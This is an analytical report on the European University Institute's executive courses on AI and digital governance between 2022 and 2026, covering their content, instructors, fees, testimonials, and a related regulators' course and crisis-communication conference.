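*Scholarships for WB participants* (wbc-rti.info, 2022) announced that the network would offer five scholarships for the first edition to candidates from the Western Balkans and the EU's other neighbours. All five went to people from the Western Balkans, who made up roughly a fifth of the group or more. The network then looked for sponsors to fund more places in 2023, offering them publicity and possibly a speaker on the programme. This could give a technology company some influence over what officials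 heard. The 2025 price list includes discounts but no scholarships.

Participants in 2022 gave the course an average satisfaction score of 4.4 out of 5. The ETGN published the score in its brochure for sponsors but did not say how many people answered. If all 26 participants did, one person switching from 5 to 1 would lower the average by about 0.15. If only ten did, it would fall by 0.4. The comments in the brochure praise the mix of speakers and participants, and one praises the catering. The score is decent evidence that people enjoyed the four days, but nobody tested what they had learned about AI or asked their employers months later whether they worked differently.

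## The online course on AI and governance, and what followed it

The four-day summer school spent one morning on AI. In early 2025 the STG ran a five-week online course on the subject, "AI and Governance: Embracing and Harnessing AI for the Public Good". AI governance then became an elective in the EUI's part-time master's degree, the Global Executive Master (GEM). Meanwhile, a different part of the institute offered regulators practice in enforcing digital law.

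### Eighteen hours online

The course had nine live Zoom sessions, each from 3 to 5 p.m., according to the European University Institute's *AI and Governance*. The first was on 28 January 2025 and the last on 25 February. ReSPA's *AI and Governance* (2025) also gives these dates, which fit a pattern of two sessions a week with only one in the final week. Participants used materials on a closed learning platform.

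The organisers promised "a high-level awareness" of AI rather than technical skill. They wanted to attract officials who write AI policy for national governments, EU institutions and international organisations, and people in fields such as education, labour and trade who needed to know how AI would affect their work.

The course covered six main themes: why AI matters, what it means for human rights, the role of private companies, inequality, uses of AI in different policy fields, and where the technology is heading. An even split of the 18 hours would allow three hours per theme, including group work.

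The organisers described AI as a possible "leveler/catalyst for inequality", and an invented example shows how it could be either. If one caseworker handles 10 files a day and another handles 20, an AI tool that raises them to 18 and 22 narrows the gap from 10 files to 4. But if only the faster caseworker's office can afford the tool, the gap widens to 12. A government that wants to narrow the gap has to consider who gets the tool as well as how good it is.

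Participants also did small projects with online data about AI, such as a fact sheet of key figures for their own area of work. This exercise is useful because the share of companies that use AI can differ widely from the share of employees who use it, and an official who confuses the two will give a minister the wrong picture.

### Arguing for another country

In online break-out rooms, participants discussed the pros and cons of hard and soft law. International rules raise a problem that national legislatures don't face, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Suppose ten governments want AI companies to report serious accidents, but only four would sign a binding treaty, while all ten would accept a voluntary code. If most of the large AI companies are in the other six countries, the code would cover them and the treaty wouldn't. But under the code, a company could stop reporting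 as soon as it had an embarrassing accident. In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

Participants also represented different countries in mock meetings. An Italian official might have to represent Japan in the negotiation on accident reports. The official would have to work out what Japan wants, which is probably to avoid a binding duty, and why. If it is because strict rules might discourage investment, there is room for a deal. Japan could accept reporting to its own ministry but not to an international body, or accept a text saying that companies "should" report but not that they "shall".

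The exercise makes officials make a good case for a policy they may dislike. Someone who usually defends the AI Act has to find the best arguments against it, and may learn which objections are serious. But a mock negotiator has no minister to consult and no companies lobbying at home, and so concedes too easily. Time is also short. If eight delegations each speak twice for five minutes, they use 80 minutes of a two-hour session, which leaves 40 for instructions, bargaining and discussion afterwards.

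### What the course may have taught about EU law

No EU law appears in the course description, not even the AI Act, but the Act very likely came up in the course. Its first bans and its duty on AI literacy began to apply five days after the opening session. The Act was also the obvious example for a debate about hard law on AI.

It is much harder to infer how thoroughly the instructors covered the Act, including its risk categories, or whether they approved of it. The organisers' interest in "the factors that both align and separate countries" suggests that the course presented the EU's approach as one of several.

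The learning outcomes are better evidence, and none of them is a legal skill. Participants would learn to assess threats such as bias, misinformation and economic disruption, and to involve companies and civil society in making policy. They would not necessarily learn to tell whether a system counts as high-risk. A ministry that bought the course to meet its AI literacy duty would have given its staff useful background, but they would still have needed training on the systems they used.

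### The instructors

George Papaconstantinou, the former Greek finance minister who had helped run the 2023 summer school, directed the course and taught on it. The EUI also spells his name Georgios Papakonstantinou. The EUI's 2025 catalogue lists him as acting director of the STG. By September 2026, Johanna Mair was the school's director and Papaconstantinou was academic director of the GEM, according to the EUI's *September Orientation Programme 2026-27* (2026).

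The best-known instructor was José Manuel Barroso, president of the European Commission from 2004 to 2014 and a part-time professor at the school. His Commission proposed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in 2012, so he had experience initiating major digital legislation. He left office more than six years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

Claus Haugaard Sørensen had been a head of cabinet and a director-general at the Commission. Hussein Kassim, a political scientist who studies the Commission, was a professor at the University of East Anglia's Centre for Competition Policy. Gaia Taffoni was a research fellow at the STG.

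Two of the five had held senior posts in an EU institution, and another studied one. None had a listed post in technical AI work. The team was well suited to explaining why governments disagree and how a proposal gets through the EU institutions, but less suited to the promised session on the "current technological frontier of AI", unless guest speakers took part.

### Fees and testimonials

The full fee was €2,500, or about €139 per hour of teaching. The EUI advertised three discounts, but the discounted prices do not match the stated percentages.

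| Discount | Stated reduction | Fee at that reduction | Fee listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early registration | 10% | €2,250 | €1,000 |
| Public officials, NGO staff and others | 15% | €2,125 | €2,000 |
| Alumni and ETGN certificate | 20% | €2,000 | €800 |

Someone may have left in prices from another course, since €800 is exactly 20% off €1,000. A "custom fee" of €1,500 for groups "to be defined here" looks like unfinished template text. The full fee is probably right, but it's unclear what anyone with a discount paid.

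The three testimonials beside the course description are about other courses, so they are not evidence of the AI course's quality. In its catalogue, the EUI attributes them to participants in a digital finance academy for financial supervisors, a course on electricity regulation and an autumn school on competition law. The EUI also shortened or reworded them. In the catalogue, Jelena Popović, a Serbian competition official, also praises a discussion of pricing algorithms, the only part of the three testimonials that comes close to AI. The version used for the AI course omits this.

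### The Global Executive Master

The GEM started in September 2024 with 31 participants, according to the European University Institute's *Florence School of Transnat10nal Governance* (2025). Students earn 70 credits, slightly more than in a full-time academic year, and spend over 25 days in residence, partly in Florence and partly on study visits.

Tuition is €28,000, not counting travel and accommodation, according to the European University Institute's January 2026 brochure, *The EUI Global Executive Master*. Applicants can combine discounts of 10% for applying early, 10% for working in public administration and 5% for having studied at the EUI before. Someone who qualified for all three would pay €21,000 if the percentages are added together. The 5% discount is worth €1,400, more than half the full price of the 2025 AI course.

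The third cohort, 27 people from 23 countries, started on 27 September, according to the European University Institute's *Florence School of Transnational Governance*. The announcement gives no year, but it must be 2026 because the school has admitted one cohort each year since 2024. The EUI says the programme "keeps growing" and has 76 people enrolled, a total that probably includes everyone who has ever started. The percentages in the January brochure are consistent with a combined 49 people in the first two cohorts. The second would then have had only 18, making the third larger than the second but smaller than the first.

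All students take a first-year module on data, led by the economist Tommaso Nannicini. It covers the difference between prediction and causation, which matters whenever a government acts on an AI system's output. For example, a model might correctly predict that people who visit a job centre often will stay unemployed for longer. Closing the job centre would not get them back to work, because the visits are a sign of their difficulty finding work, not its cause. Students also take a compulsory module in Brussels on strategic foresight with Andrea Renda, who taught the AI sessions at the summer school.

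### AI governance as an elective

In their second year, GEM students choose five electives. To specialise in one of four tracks, they must take at least three electives from it and write their final project in the same field. The January 2026 brochure lists three electives in the "Tech and Governance" track: "Artificial intelligence and governance", "Regulating digital platforms", and "Innovation and digital infrastructure". Anyone specialising in technology must therefore take the AI course.

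The AI elective takes place online in the spring of the second year, according to the European University Institute's *Programme structure*. The first cohort reached that point in 2026, so the EUI probably first taught the elective then. It is the clearest successor to the 2025 course. According to their descriptions, both courses familiarise participants with the issues that unite and divide countries and emphasise the interplay of public and private governance.

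The newer description has more about diplomacy and conflict between states, and mentions that AI could be an existential threat to humanity. The elective also counts towards the track on geopolitics and security. The description again includes no EU law.

Andrew Wyckoff, who leads the elective, was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation when it adopted its AI principles in 2019. These principles are soft law, so he has direct experience with the kind of agreement that participants debated in 2025. His background is also closer to technology policy than those of the instructors listed for the earlier course.

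It is unclear whether people outside the GEM could take the AI elective in 2026. The EUI says it offers the geopolitics elective as a separate course, but does not say this about the AI elective.

### The elective on digital infrastructure

The EUI sold the elective on infrastructure separately, as "Digital Infrastructure and the State", which ran online from 19 November to 17 December 2025. Part of it concerned digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that many services can rely on, such as electronic identity cards and payment networks. If every agency builds its own way to check who a citizen is, the citizen needs many passwords and the state pays many times for the same work. But a single shared system can fail everywhere at once, and whoever controls it has a lot of power.

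The European University Institute's *Digital Infrastructure and the State* (2025) lists four weekly lectures, on technical standards, telecom networks, cloud computing and digital public infrastructure. Each lecture lasted 90 minutes and had a group exercise of the same length. The fourth used the "EuroStack", a proposal for Europe to build more of its own digital technology, from chips to software. The course ended with a round table that included speakers from Deutsche Telekom and the software company SAP, both of which could gain from European spending on such technology.

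AI does not appear in any session title, although AI services depend on the data centres and networks that the course covered. The standard price was €750 for about 12 hours plus the round table, far less per hour than the AI course. The assessment was stricter. The basic certificate required completing weekly quizzes, and the highest one also required attending every class, joining the forum discussions and submitting an individual assignment.

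In the curriculum from October 2026, infrastructure is no longer an elective, and the technology track consists of AI governance, platform regulation and digital finance. Because there are only three electives in the track, students who specialise in technology still have to take the one on AI.

### A course for regulators

The EUI's most detailed public programme on EU digital law is for a course that the STG does not run. "New Trends in Digital Regulation: AI, Data, and Cooperation in Practice" took place near Florence from 25 to 28 May 2026. The European University Institute's *CDS Executive Training Courses 2026* (2026) lists the Centre for a Digital Society, part of the EUI's Robert Schuman Centre, as the main organiser. The University of Florence and the OECD's secretariat were partners. The course was for officials from data protection, competition, telecoms and financial authorities,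 among others.

On the first morning, three EUI researchers spent 75 minutes on the "EU digital acquis", the body of EU law on digital matters. It includes the AI Act, the data protection regulation and separate laws on online services, large platforms and access to data. That left about 15 minutes for each of the five major laws, enough to explain how they fit together but not how to apply them.

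The practical work came in three simulations, which took just over six of the course's hours. The European University Institute's *New trends in digital regulation* (2026) gives their titles and leaders:

- Erik Longo and Fabio Seferi of the University of Florence led one on public authorities and regulatory sandboxes, after an hour's lecture on the subject.
- Officials from the Dutch data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor led one on how a new agency could classify AI systems by risk and oversee them.
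- Molly Lesher of the OECD led one on making countries' cybersecurity rules consistent.

The second simulation is the closest to the daily work of applying the AI Act. A new agency might, for example, receive a list of 40 systems from other public bodies. It could sort the spam filters and chatbots quickly, but for a tool that ranks job applicants it would have to find out what the tool does, who is responsible for it and whether an exception applies. It would also have to decide what to do if a ministry described its system too vaguely to classify. Participants did the simulation six weeks before the EU formally postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so they may have planned for deadlines that were about to change.

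The mock meetings in the STG's course trained participants to negotiate. Someone representing Japan had to persuade other governments to accept a text, whereas someone running the imaginary agency had to apply an existing text with limited staff. Officials who draft or negotiate policy would probably have got more from the STG's course, and those who inspect systems more from the one in May.

The next edition is scheduled for 12 to 14 April 2027, according to the European University Institute's *New Trends in Digital Regulation* (2026). The regular fee is €1,500, or €1,200 for public authorities. Early registration can reduce these fees to €900 and €800 respectively.

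### AI in crisis communication

The STG's most recent work on AI with an outside institution concerns communication. On 5 and 6 November 2026, the school and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund for governments, brought together policymakers, press officers and communication researchers. According to the European University Institute, they discussed AI as both a tool and a threat in a crisis and tested draft principles for a handbook.

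During a bank run, for instance, a finance ministry could use AI to find a false rumour among thousands of online comments before it spreads. But someone else could use AI to make a video of the minister announcing that the banks will close. The ministry would then have to prove the video is fake while people queue for their money.

The school's partnership with the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) did not initially focus on AI. The school held a workshop for the ESM in April 2024 and a training course in Luxembourg that December. The two institutions then published a handbook with eight principles for public bodies, which drew partly on executive courses, according to the ESM's *EUI-ESM Conference on Crisis Communication* (2025).

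AI played a larger part in their conference in Florence in November 2025. *EUI–ESM Conference on Crisis Communication* (Bojovic, 2025) summarises the talks. Dimitrios Kanelis of Germany's central bank presented an AI tool that classifies the tone of statements on monetary policy and is designed to explain its results. Dmitry Erokhin, a researcher at an institute near Vienna, used AI to analyse more than 76,000 YouTube comments about the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. He found widespread misinformation and distrust, and suggested that authorities could use live monitoring to answer rumours before they spread.

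Erokhin's study shows that software can sort a very large number of comments quickly. It is weaker evidence of what the public believed, because YouTube commenters are not a representative sample and the angriest may write the most. An analysis of old comments also doesn't show that a press office could have acted on the results in time.

Jakov Bojovic, the conference's scientific coordinator, leads the GEM's compulsory module on policy communication. The module already covers crisis communication, so he could easily use the new handbook there.
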